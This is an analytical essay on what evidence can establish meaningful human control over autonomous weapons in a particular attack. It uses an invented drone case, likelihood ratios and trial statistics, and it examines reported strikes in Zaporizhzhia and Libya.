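# Claims of meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons that the evidence does not support

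## What does a claim of meaningful human control assert?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time, authority and means to decide whether to use force in a given attack. Diplomats, campaigners and armed forces have argued over the phrase since 2013, mostly at meetings in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have still not reached an agreement on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding. Governments meanwhile continue to say that the weapons they field are under human control. That claim can mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning may be no evidence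 for another.

### Weapons, targeting software and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes such weapons as acting on sensor data rather than human choice. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in an AFP report carried by Gulf News, counts the anti-personnel mine as an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. A drone that a remote pilot flies and fires does not meet the definition.

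A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. The Pentagon announced such tools in June 2026, and its chief digital and AI officer promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", as reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing Bloomberg. De Roucy-Rochegonde doubts that such software avoids the question of autonomy simply because a person formally makes the decision, and asks what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendation.

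Soldiers and engineers usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British disarmament group Article 36, reproduces a 2012 answer to Parliament in which the British government described its Reaper drones this way, saying that every use of a weapon depended on commands from the flight crew. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship, works like this in its automatic mode. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the American term for this arrangement, "operator-supervised". With people out of the loop, nobody can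 intervene after launch, as with SMArt 155, an artillery shell whose submunitions look for vehicles with their own sensors.

Terms such as "human in the loop" can hide which decisions a person makes. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in Ukraine carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. If a pilot has already picked the target and the software only steers, the drone is comparable to a homing missile, which US policy calls semi-autonomous. If the software can pick a different target on the way in, the drone is an autonomous weapon for those 500 metres, and "human in the loop" describes only the earlier part of the flight. Official statements can be similarly unclear. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Yet the targeting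 doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, which puts them on the loop. Whether the official's statement fits that doctrine depends on which decisions count as critical.

Heather Roff, a political scientist who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, would stop describing control in terms of a loop. She writes in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that nobody has physical control over an arrow or a bomb after releasing it, and that a button under someone's finger adds little. For her, control consists of the processes and rules by which people manage the use of force. This seems right, but it leaves open whether those processes and rules put anyone in a position to decide on a particular occasion.

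### Where the phrase came from, and its rivals

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to a British minister's claim of control. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The group Article 36 compared his words with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human authority, would be a small technical step, and it would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could apply the laws of war properly. The minister's promise and the note are compatible only if "human control" means very little. It can mean that little because, as Article 36 pointed out, someone always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon.

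Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It wanted operators and planners to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, an operator to start the attack by a positive action, and the people involved to be accountable for the result. It added that control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed separate, timely consideration.

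*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing that Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote for the Geneva meeting of April 2016, treats "meaningful" mainly as a placeholder for requirements that governments still have to settle. Moyes had coined the phrase, and Roff later recalled that in private he called it a political concept, meant to bring states to the negotiating table. It started that conversation very well but has worked less well as a standard. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that even the 2013 paper uses the phrase both as a commitment about each attack and as a test that separates forbidden weapons from permitted ones. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers had begun to leave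 out "over individual attacks", and urged them to specify whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over an attack.

The American wording is slightly older. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), issued that November, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats the phrase, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) called a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, but in November AFP still reported the phrase as the American position.

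This requirement concerns design. The system must allow human judgment, but that does not ensure that anyone exercises it during an attack. The directive also requires users to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. But because it permits autonomous weapons, it cannot require a person to judge each target in every attack. The word "appropriate" loosens the standard further. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version. The United States defends the looseness as realistic. In its submission to the UN, which Zamani quotes, it says that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, since a computer might do some tasks better than a person, and it warns that a focus on "control" would obscure the real difficulties.

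Roff thinks the dispute over wording has no substance. The American Law of War Manual places the duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm on persons, never on weapons, and she thinks meaningful human control means the same thing. She may well be right about the legal duties, but the two phrases need different evidence. A design review can satisfy the American wording, while only facts about an attack can satisfy Article 36's.

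France speaks of "appropriate control" by a military commander. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the defence ministry's AI agency told AFP that the scope of this control depends on how critical the system is and on the operational context. France forbids itself fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones. The French wording, as Sebastien gave it, mentions only a commander, who may be far from the attack in distance and time, whereas the American wording also mentions operators. Britain has since settled on "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the phrase as recognising a line but complained that it lacked detail. A government can judge that it meets any of these formulas without telling the public who decided on a given strike.

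### The weapon, the deployment and the engagement

Speakers who say that a weapon is under human control may mean that people can control it, which trials can show. They may instead be describing a deployment, and mean that an armed force has arranged its staffing, training, orders and search areas so that people do control the weapon in use. Or they may mean that a person controlled a particular engagement, which is one attack on one target or group of targets.

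An invented case shows how some of these can hold while others fail. An army buys a drone that searches a marked area for military trucks and dives on what it finds. Fifteen seconds before impact, the drone sends a picture to an operator, who can call off the attack. The abort signal takes five seconds to work, so she has ten seconds to decide. The signal worked in all two hundred trials. The army trains its operators, gives each of them at most two drones, keeps the search area away from villages and orders operators to look at every picture. One night, both of an operator's drones find a target at the same moment. She spends nine seconds on one picture, sees an army truck and lets the attack continue. Two seconds later, she opens the other picture and sees a farm lorry with people on the back, but only four seconds remain, which is too late for the abort signal to stop the attack.

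The operator controlled the attack on the army truck, even though she did nothing, because she could have stopped it if the picture had shown something else. Nobody controlled the attack on the lorry, but the claim about the weapon is still true, and so is the claim about the deployment, at least as people ordinarily mean it.

The deployment was badly organised, since one operator could not handle two alerts at once, and the army ought to change the rule. But all armies rely on arrangements that give control in most attacks and fail in a few. On a stricter reading, a single uncontrolled attack would refute the claim about the deployment. That would make the claim harder to establish, but the staffing plan still would not be evidence about the attack on the lorry. When the commander sent the drones into the area, he decided that they would attack trucks there. He did not decide to attack this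 lorry, and could not have, so sending the drones did not give him control over both attacks. Roff and Moyes reject the view that a decision like his is enough, for a legal reason. They argue that because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires precautions from those who plan or decide upon an attack, someone at the operational or strategic level cannot stand in for judgement about the attack itself.

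Zamani, by contrast, thinks meaningful human control works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test of conduct in battle, where it may fail. If he is right, officials should make claims only about weapons and deployments, and avoid statements that an ordinary listener will take to be about a strike in the news.

### False claims, lies and unsupported claims

Suppose the army's spokesman announces the next morning that a person controlled both attacks. His statement is false about the lorry, whatever he believes. If he has read the timings and makes the statement to mislead, he is lying. If he has only the trial report, the duty roster and a log with the same entries for both attacks (operator present, picture sent, no abort), he is sincere but his claim is unsupported. Nothing in these records distinguishes the lorry from the army truck, so although his claim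 about the truck happens to be true, he has no better grounds for it than for his claim about the lorry.

An unsupported claim of control may still be true, so calling it a lie also goes beyond the evidence. The claim should be described as "not established", meaning that the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. Outsiders will often be unable to conclude more than this because, according to Anews, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

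The spokesman needed to show effective control, meaning that a person's judgement could have changed the outcome of the engagement. (Lawyers also use the term in a different sense, for a commander's power over subordinates.) The operator had effective control over the attack on the truck. She had only nominal control over the attack on the lorry, because although she was present, with a working abort button and an order to use it, she could not in practice have changed what happened. Nominal control can also take the form of approval, which Article 36 (2015) had in mind when it insisted that control be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) raises the further possibility that a user has all the machinery of control but no obligation to use it, like the owner of a kill switch "that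 you'll never touch". Whether such a user has effective control depends on whether she has the time and the information to use the switch, and the presence of the switch is not evidence that she has either.

The distinction matters in practice when people act on an unsupported claim as if it were proven. Assessors may count an ineffective safeguard as a working one and so underestimate the weapon's danger. Investigators may hold an operator responsible who could not have changed the outcome. If they look no further than the operator, the armed force may leave the cause of the failure uncorrected, and it can recur in the next deployment.

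## What evidence would show that a person controlled a particular attack?

The claim that the hypothetical drone operator controlled the attack on the army truck means that the attack would have stopped if she had judged that it should. She let it continue, so nobody saw whether it would have stopped. Part of the evidence for effective control therefore has to show what would have happened if she had judged differently.

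Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. Records of the attack can establish what the operator saw and when. Trials are needed to estimate what would have happened if the operator had pressed the button, and they help only if their conditions resembled those of the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that confidence in this resemblance falls as the battlefield becomes more cluttered and uncertain.

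### Five conditions

A person's judgement can change the outcome of an attack only if she has relevant information about the target and its surroundings and understands how the weapon will behave. She also needs time to judge, authority to refuse and a working means to stop the attack. These conditions draw on three accounts of meaningful human control, each of which divides the idea differently.

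Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill three roles in every use of a weapon. As "fail-safe actor", a person keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As "accountability attractor", she is involved enough in the decision for a court to hold her responsible if the attack is a crime. As "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a person, not a machine, decides whether someone lives. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turns the group's earlier demands into questions for governments that review new weapons, such as what information the weapon sends back to a commander and whether the commander can switch it off after activation.

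| Condition | Evidence that would support it | Common substitute that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | A time-stamped recording of what the operator's screen displayed | An approval click, or a log entry that the system sent a picture |
| Understanding of the weapon | Training records for the current software, and tests of whether representative operators can predict its errors | A certificate of attendance |
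| Time to judge | Timings from the attack, compared with the time representative operators need under the same workload | A policy that operators must examine every target |
| Authority to refuse | The rules of engagement in force, and records of earlier refusals and their consequences | A job title |
| Working means to stop the attack | Tests of the abort function under realistic conditions, and the state of the radio link during the attack | An abort button in the design |

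The screen recording matters because an operator may not open a picture sent to her console, or the picture may be too blurred to help her. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) want the display to present the machine's data in a form people can understand and to explain why the machine proposes a particular target. They concede that such explanations are hard to get from machine learning. A label such as "military truck, 94 per cent" would not be enough, since it gives the operator the machine's conclusion and nothing to check it against.

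Operators can go wrong even with a good display. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways: they may know too little about the system, trust it too much, or lack awareness of its surroundings. Accepting a machine's output without adequate checking because one trusts it too much is called automation bias. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, it gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made. To test whether operators can resist it, testers have to include wrong targets in the trial, because an operator who approves a hundred correct targets in a row may be checking all of them or none. The participants should also be ordinary crews with an ordinary workload, because the engineers who built the weapon already know where it tends to fail. Training also goes out of date. Article 36 points out that a software change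 can fundamentally alter how people exercise control.

Investigators can easily overstate how much time an operator had. The other drone's alert used up the ten seconds the operator had to judge the picture of the lorry. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person does not guarantee that she is effective, particularly when the system works far faster than a person can. The operator's sense of having been in control is worth recording, but it may not match the timings. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, combines drivers' reports with measures of their behaviour, and investigators of an attack would need both kinds of evidence.

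Authority is probably the hardest condition to test, because someone who refuses a target in a trial risks nothing. The rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may use force, are some evidence of authority if they let the operator refuse a target on her own judgement. A record of what happened to operators who did refuse would be better evidence.

The abort signal worked in all two hundred trials. That is good evidence, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. The figure also applies only to conditions like those of the trials. If nobody was jamming radio signals during the trials, the results are weak evidence that the abort signal would work on a night when someone was. Article 36 therefore asks for data from tests in "sufficiently realistic conditions".

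A weapon's official description cannot replace this evidence. Amoroso and Tamburrini rank arrangements on five levels of decreasing human control, of which the fourth puts a person on the loop and the fifth leaves people out of it. The invented drone was officially at the fourth level in both attacks, but in the attack on the lorry it was effectively at the fifth. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the fifth level incompatible with meaningful human control unless limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target can still be reliably traced to a person.

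### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from "guidance control", a concept from the philosophical debate about free will, and set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the system's behaviour has to vary with those reasons, so it would have acted differently if they had been different. The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and can bear moral responsibility for it.

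*Meaningful human control* (2021) applies the tracking condition to a "human-AI system", so the drone and its operator can count as one system. In the attack on the army truck, that system tracked the relevant reason, because the operator would have called it off if the picture had shown farm workers. In the attack on the lorry, the picture showed farm workers and the attack went ahead.

Tracing may give a different result. Suppose the commander who gave the operator two drones knew that both might find a target at once. The commander then understood the danger and can answer for it, even though nobody could have saved the people on the lorry once the drone had found it. Evidence for tracing can therefore identify a responsible person without showing that anyone had effective control over the attack.

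The tracking and tracing conditions might both be met without an operator. A drone that reliably recognised civilians and turned away from them would respond to an important moral reason, as tracking requires, and its designers might understand it well enough to satisfy tracing. On this account, the drone could be under meaningful human control even if nobody could intervene after launch. Article 36 would object because it calls for a potential for timely intervention.

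In another respect, tracking requires more than a working abort button. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action, such as an intention to brake now, and more distant ones, and points out that a system can track the close ones perfectly while failing to track the others. For instance, a drone might obey every abort command but have a camera too poor to show that the soldiers below are surrendering. The drone would then respond to the operator's immediate intentions but not to her side's wider aim of sparing people who surrender.

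The tracking and tracing conditions do not define what an assessor should measure. *Meaningful human control* noted in 2021 that researchers still had to specify the general properties a system needs to meet these conditions. Testers can, however, check for tracking by replacing the army truck with a farm lorry, keeping the workload, weather and timing the same, and seeing whether the operator and the drone still attack.

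### Assurance cases and defeaters

An assessor who follows this advice has screen recordings, trial results, orders and training files, and must explain how they bear on one attack. The assessor can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Safety engineers use assurance cases for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. The assessor states a precise claim, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly, and writes down why the smaller claims would together establish the larger one.

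Suppose the army wants to prove that its operator controlled the attack on the lorry. It divides the claim into five smaller claims, one for each condition. To show that the operator had enough time, it cites a trial in which operators needed at most eight seconds to judge a picture, and a design document that gives them ten. It then argues that ten seconds was enough. A reader can see the assumptions behind this step only if the army writes it down. One assumption is that the operator was free to look at the picture as soon as it arrived.

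A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim or a step in the argument for it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a screen recording in which the operator opens the picture eleven seconds after it arrived. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, which may still be true. For example, if each operator in the trial handled one drone, the eight-second figure may be correct but not apply to an operator with two.

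The army could respond to this doubt about its evidence by running a trial with simultaneous alerts. It could also restrict its claim to attacks in which only one drone needed attention, but the claim would then no longer cover the lorry attack. If the army does neither and has no recording of the screen, it has not shown that a person controlled the attack. What else an assessor may infer from the missing recording depends on why it is missing.

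### Why all the conditions must hold

An operator with good information, full authority and a reliable abort button cannot affect the attack if the weapon strikes before she can react. An operator who has a minute to spare but no working radio link cannot affect it either. Without information, she could still stop the attack, but only by guessing, so the outcome would not depend on her judgement of the target.

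How much of each is enough varies by case. A target profile is the sensor data that a weapon treats as the sign of a target. Article 36 observes that a weapon with a broad profile may need tighter limits on area and duration than one with a narrow profile. An operator may need less time when the picture is clear, but still needs enough time to look at it.

Different people can meet different conditions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Merel Ekelhof finds that control is spread across the targeting process rather than located at the trigger. This seems a fair description of how armed forces work. An analyst might recognise the lorry and warn the operator who has the abort button. The army would then need evidence that such a warning could have reached the operator in time.

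Nayak and colleagues themselves measure control with a weighted average. Their paper concerns cyber weapons, which attack computer systems, but scoring control of a physical weapon this way would raise the same difficulty. They rate a weapon from 0 to 1 on five criteria: how well the deploying state understands it (weighted 0.25), how well the state can predict its actions (0.25), how well the state can override it (0.30), how much time the state has to intervene (0.10) and how well the state can audit its decisions afterwards (0.10). They call these weights illustrative.

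A weapon that scores 0 on time and 1 on everything else gets a total of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90. The scoring rules allow this combination. A weapon earns full marks for override if a designated operator can abort at any moment, and it earns 0 for time if each action becomes irreversible as soon as it becomes visible. The operator of such a weapon would never see an action in time to abort it, even though the abort function always works.

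Whether 0.90 passes depends on the target. The threshold is 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With the paper's example values of π = 0.85 and R = 15, the threshold is 0.875 and the weapon passes. If the target were certain to be civilian, the threshold would rise to 0.98 and the weapon would fail.

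The paper does set a minimum for each score that this weapon would fail to meet. According to a note to the theorem behind the threshold, a high total does not prove compliance, and each score must also be checked separately. At the example setting, the score for time would have to be at least 0.85. But the paper's proposed treaty language omits this minimum. Under that language, a state that wants to escape responsibility for harm must show that the weapon's total exceeded the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed parameters. A weapon that left no time to intervene could satisfy the first requirement. The drafters could fix this by adding the separate check to the treaty text.

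Even with the floor, the result would depend heavily on who scored the system. The only system that passes in the paper is a hypothetical defensive one, which Nayak and colleagues score at 0.91. When they had three instances of a language model score it independently, the totals were between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold.

Testing the conditions one at a time also does not show how often all five hold in the same attack. Suppose trials show that each holds in 90 per cent of attacks. If the failures always occur together, all five conditions hold in 90 per cent of attacks. If the failures are independent, the figure is about 59 per cent, and if no two ever occur in the same attack, it is 50 per cent. An armed force can find out which figure is closest to its own only by testing the whole sequence, with the same operator from the first alert to the abort.

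### What the duty to verify targets demands

The law of war, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take every feasible step to verify that the target is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target legally counts as a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Sari calls the last task individuation. States disagree on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty".

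The duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object under attack. In Sari's example, mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that does not settle whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry. Nobody can therefore complete the verification when activating an autonomous weapon, because there is no specific target yet. Nor can anyone finish weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage at that point, since both depend on what the target is and where it is. An order to search for military trucks therefore shows only that a commander chose a lawful category.

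The machine's share of the targeting varies. Israel's Harpy flies to an area set before launch, searches for radar signals that match a stored library, and dives on the source. People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the Harpy picks out the individual radar. Sari considers its share modest because the signal it recognises is the feature that defines this category of target. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more worried, because an enemy can move a radar next to a school or hospital and the Harpy cannot detect the change from the signal.

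Sari contrasts the Harpy with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. In standard use, an operator assigns the SPICE-250 a target, but Sari's version searches an area for several kinds of military vehicle by learned visual features. Those features only stand in for the legally relevant ones, so evidence about such a weapon would have to include how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

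The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the legal assessments themselves. Because people no longer intervene after activation, it wants them to assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. Sari replies that people cannot classify an object that nobody has found yet. He argues that if only people may classify targets, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The ICRC calls for limits on area and time, and its approach looks most workable where these are so tight that anything matching the weapon's target profile is bound to be military. On Sari's analysis, though, the weapon would still make the final identification.

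Sari concludes that the treaty does not reserve any of the four tasks for people. The duty to verify targets requires people's involvement if, other things being equal, they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. But if involving them would slow the attack so much that the military advantage would be lost, a sufficiently reliable machine may do all four tasks, provided that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. If he is right, an attack can be lawful without anyone having controlled it, and a government can prove that it met the duty to verify without proving effective control.

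An approval click may also affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The draft text before the Geneva expert group in June 2026 excludes from that category weapons for which the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine the specific target. Sari takes seriously the worry that a person who merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals could be enough to exclude a weapon. To apply the exclusion properly, states would need evidence that this person had the information, time and authority to choose differently.

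## What can an assessor conclude when the evidence is missing?

Assessors who ask for screen recordings, timings and trial results will often get only a log of approvals, or nothing. They can still reach one of three verdicts. The claim that a person controlled an attack is supported if good evidence shows that the operator had the information, understanding, time, authority and means to change the outcome, and no serious doubt about that evidence remains. The claim is contradicted if good evidence shows that any of these conditions failed. In all other cases, the claim is not established.

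It takes much more to support a claim than to contradict it, so "not established" will be the usual verdict on a real strike.

A verdict of "not established" does not mean that the machine acted alone. If the army in the invented drone case had lost its recordings and timings, meaningful human control would be "not established" for both attacks, although the operator did control the one on the army truck. Even evidence that contradicts a claim of meaningful control would not prove that the weapon was autonomous. Someone with only nominal control may have approved the target, and a pilot may then have dropped an ordinary bomb on it.

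The verdict also does not allow anyone to assume there was control. With the recordings lost, a spokesman could truthfully say that he had no evidence of a failure in either attack, even though nobody could have stopped the one on the farm lorry. If the assessor names the gap, for instance "no record of when the operator opened the picture", the army knows what to look for, and the assessor can revise the verdict if the record turns up.

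### What a log of approvals is worth

Evidence that fits two explanations equally well cannot help anyone choose between them. Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here the explanations are effective and nominal control:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | effective control) ÷ P(evidence | nominal control)

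Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the operator had effective control, then finds a recording in which the operator opened the picture within two seconds. If operators do that in 90 per cent of the attacks they control and in 30 per cent of those they do not, it is three times as likely when they have control. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives new odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

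Suppose the only evidence is a logged approval of an army truck as a target. An operator who studied the picture would approve it, and so would one who clicked without looking. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the log doesn't change the odds that the operator studied the picture. It suggests that somebody was at the console, but it doesn't show whether that person could have changed the outcome.

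A long run of approvals can be more informative, because targeting software sometimes proposes wrong targets and a careful reviewer refuses them. Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch every error approve a given recommendation with probability 0.9, and reviewers who approve everything do so with probability 1. A single approval has a ratio of 0.9, which barely changes the odds, but the ratios multiply over many approvals. Reviewers who approve everything will always produce a log of 200 approvals without a refusal. Reviewers who catch every error produce one with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Reviewers who catch half the errors refuse 5 per cent of recommendations, so their probability is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 3.5 in 100,000.

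These figures rest on several assumptions. The 10 per cent error rate has to be right for these 200 recommendations. If only 1 per cent were wrong, perfect reviewers would have a 13 per cent chance of approving all 200. The errors also have to be independent of one another. If they came in batches of 20, with each batch entirely right or entirely wrong, reviewers would have only ten occasions to refuse, and perfect reviewers would approve everything about 35 per cent of the time. The log has to include refusals, and nobody can have removed bad recommendations before the reviewers saw them. The calculation also assumes that careful reviewers never refuse a correct target. They sometimes would, which makes approving all 200 even less likely.

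If the assumptions hold, the log is very strong evidence that the reviewers were not catching errors. It is much weaker evidence about any one attack, because a reviewer who approved 199 targets without scrutiny might have studied the last one closely. Refusals in a log would not prove control either, because a reviewer could produce them by refusing one target in ten at random. An assessor therefore has to check whether the refused targets were ones that should have been refused.

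### What trials without a failure leave open

An army that lacks records of an attack may offer trial results instead. If a system gets through *n* representative trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95 per cent confidence level (the "rule of three"). After 100 clean trials, a failure rate of about 3 per cent remains possible, because a system that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same rule gives the 1.5 per cent limit for the invented drone's 200 abort tests.

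The true rate may be zero, but 100 trials cannot show that. In a campaign of a thousand attacks, a rate of 3 per cent would mean thirty attacks that nobody could stop. The army would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to one in a thousand.

The rule also applies to the log of 200 approvals. With no refusals in 200 decisions, the reviewers' true refusal rate is probably no higher than 1.5 per cent. If 10 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewers were catching at most about 15 per cent of the errors.

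### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

People who claim that a machine acted alone need evidence too. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times article, that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage believe operators programmed the drone to fly to this station. They believe that near the station it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

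A pilot may have steered the drone remotely, people may have set its destination in advance, or its own software may have selected a target. The investigators found no antennas. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news outlet's summary of the article, the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This is strong evidence against a pilot using radio. A pilot could still have steered it through a fibre-optic cable, as some do in this war, though a cable would probably have left traces in the wreckage. The lack of an antenna also does not prove that the drone selected its own target, because it could have been following a preset route, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita points out.

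The investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. That shows what the drone could have done. But a year earlier, a Ukrainian electronics expert had found the same module in a Shahed drone with a radio modem that let operators steer it by hand (Litnarovych, 2025, *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*). The module in the Zaporizhzhia drone also held images of the terrain for navigation, so it would have been useful even if people had set the exact target in advance. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but it is weaker evidence about this strike.

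The code is the best evidence for autonomous target selection. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted and that they could read which kinds of target its makers had trained it to attack, including propane tanks. A drone flying to a fixed point would have little use for such software. However, these officials belong to one side in the war. New York Times reporters saw debris from two drones that had not detonated, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. This verifies the hardware but not the code. Meduza also notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

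An assessor can only infer that the software was running on 6 July and had picked out a tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building on the way, so the place where it exploded cannot confirm the inference. The inference is reasonable, but it would be much stronger if outside experts examined the module and found that it came from this drone and had been running the recognition software.

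Whether anyone controlled the attack is a separate question. If the drone had no link to an operator, nobody could have called it off when people came into view, even if it was flying to preset coordinates. But people chose the petrol station and could have decided not to attack it, although they could not know who would be nearby when the drone arrived.

Some later accounts dropped these distinctions. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) attributed the claim that no human was in the loop to experts, but its headline left out the attribution. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), published on a Ukrainian news site, stated the inference as fact in its headline. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, went further, describing the drone as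 having "independently selected and struck a gas station" and counting the strike among the first "confirmed" cases. By Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

It is also uncertain whether the strike was the first of its kind. Bondar said it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. But an earlier OECD entry, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), described attacks by another autonomous Russian drone on groups of people, including at markets.

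### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Much less evidence supports the best-known claim of an autonomous attack. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target, among the pursuing forces' weapons. Operators can fly the Kargu-2 by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

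The panel reported that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", a group in which it put the Kargu-2 and similar munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The "or" means the sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had carried out every attack. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. But a drone that can attack without a data link may still have one, and an operator may be using it. The panel did not identify a specific autonomous attack or say that one had killed anybody.

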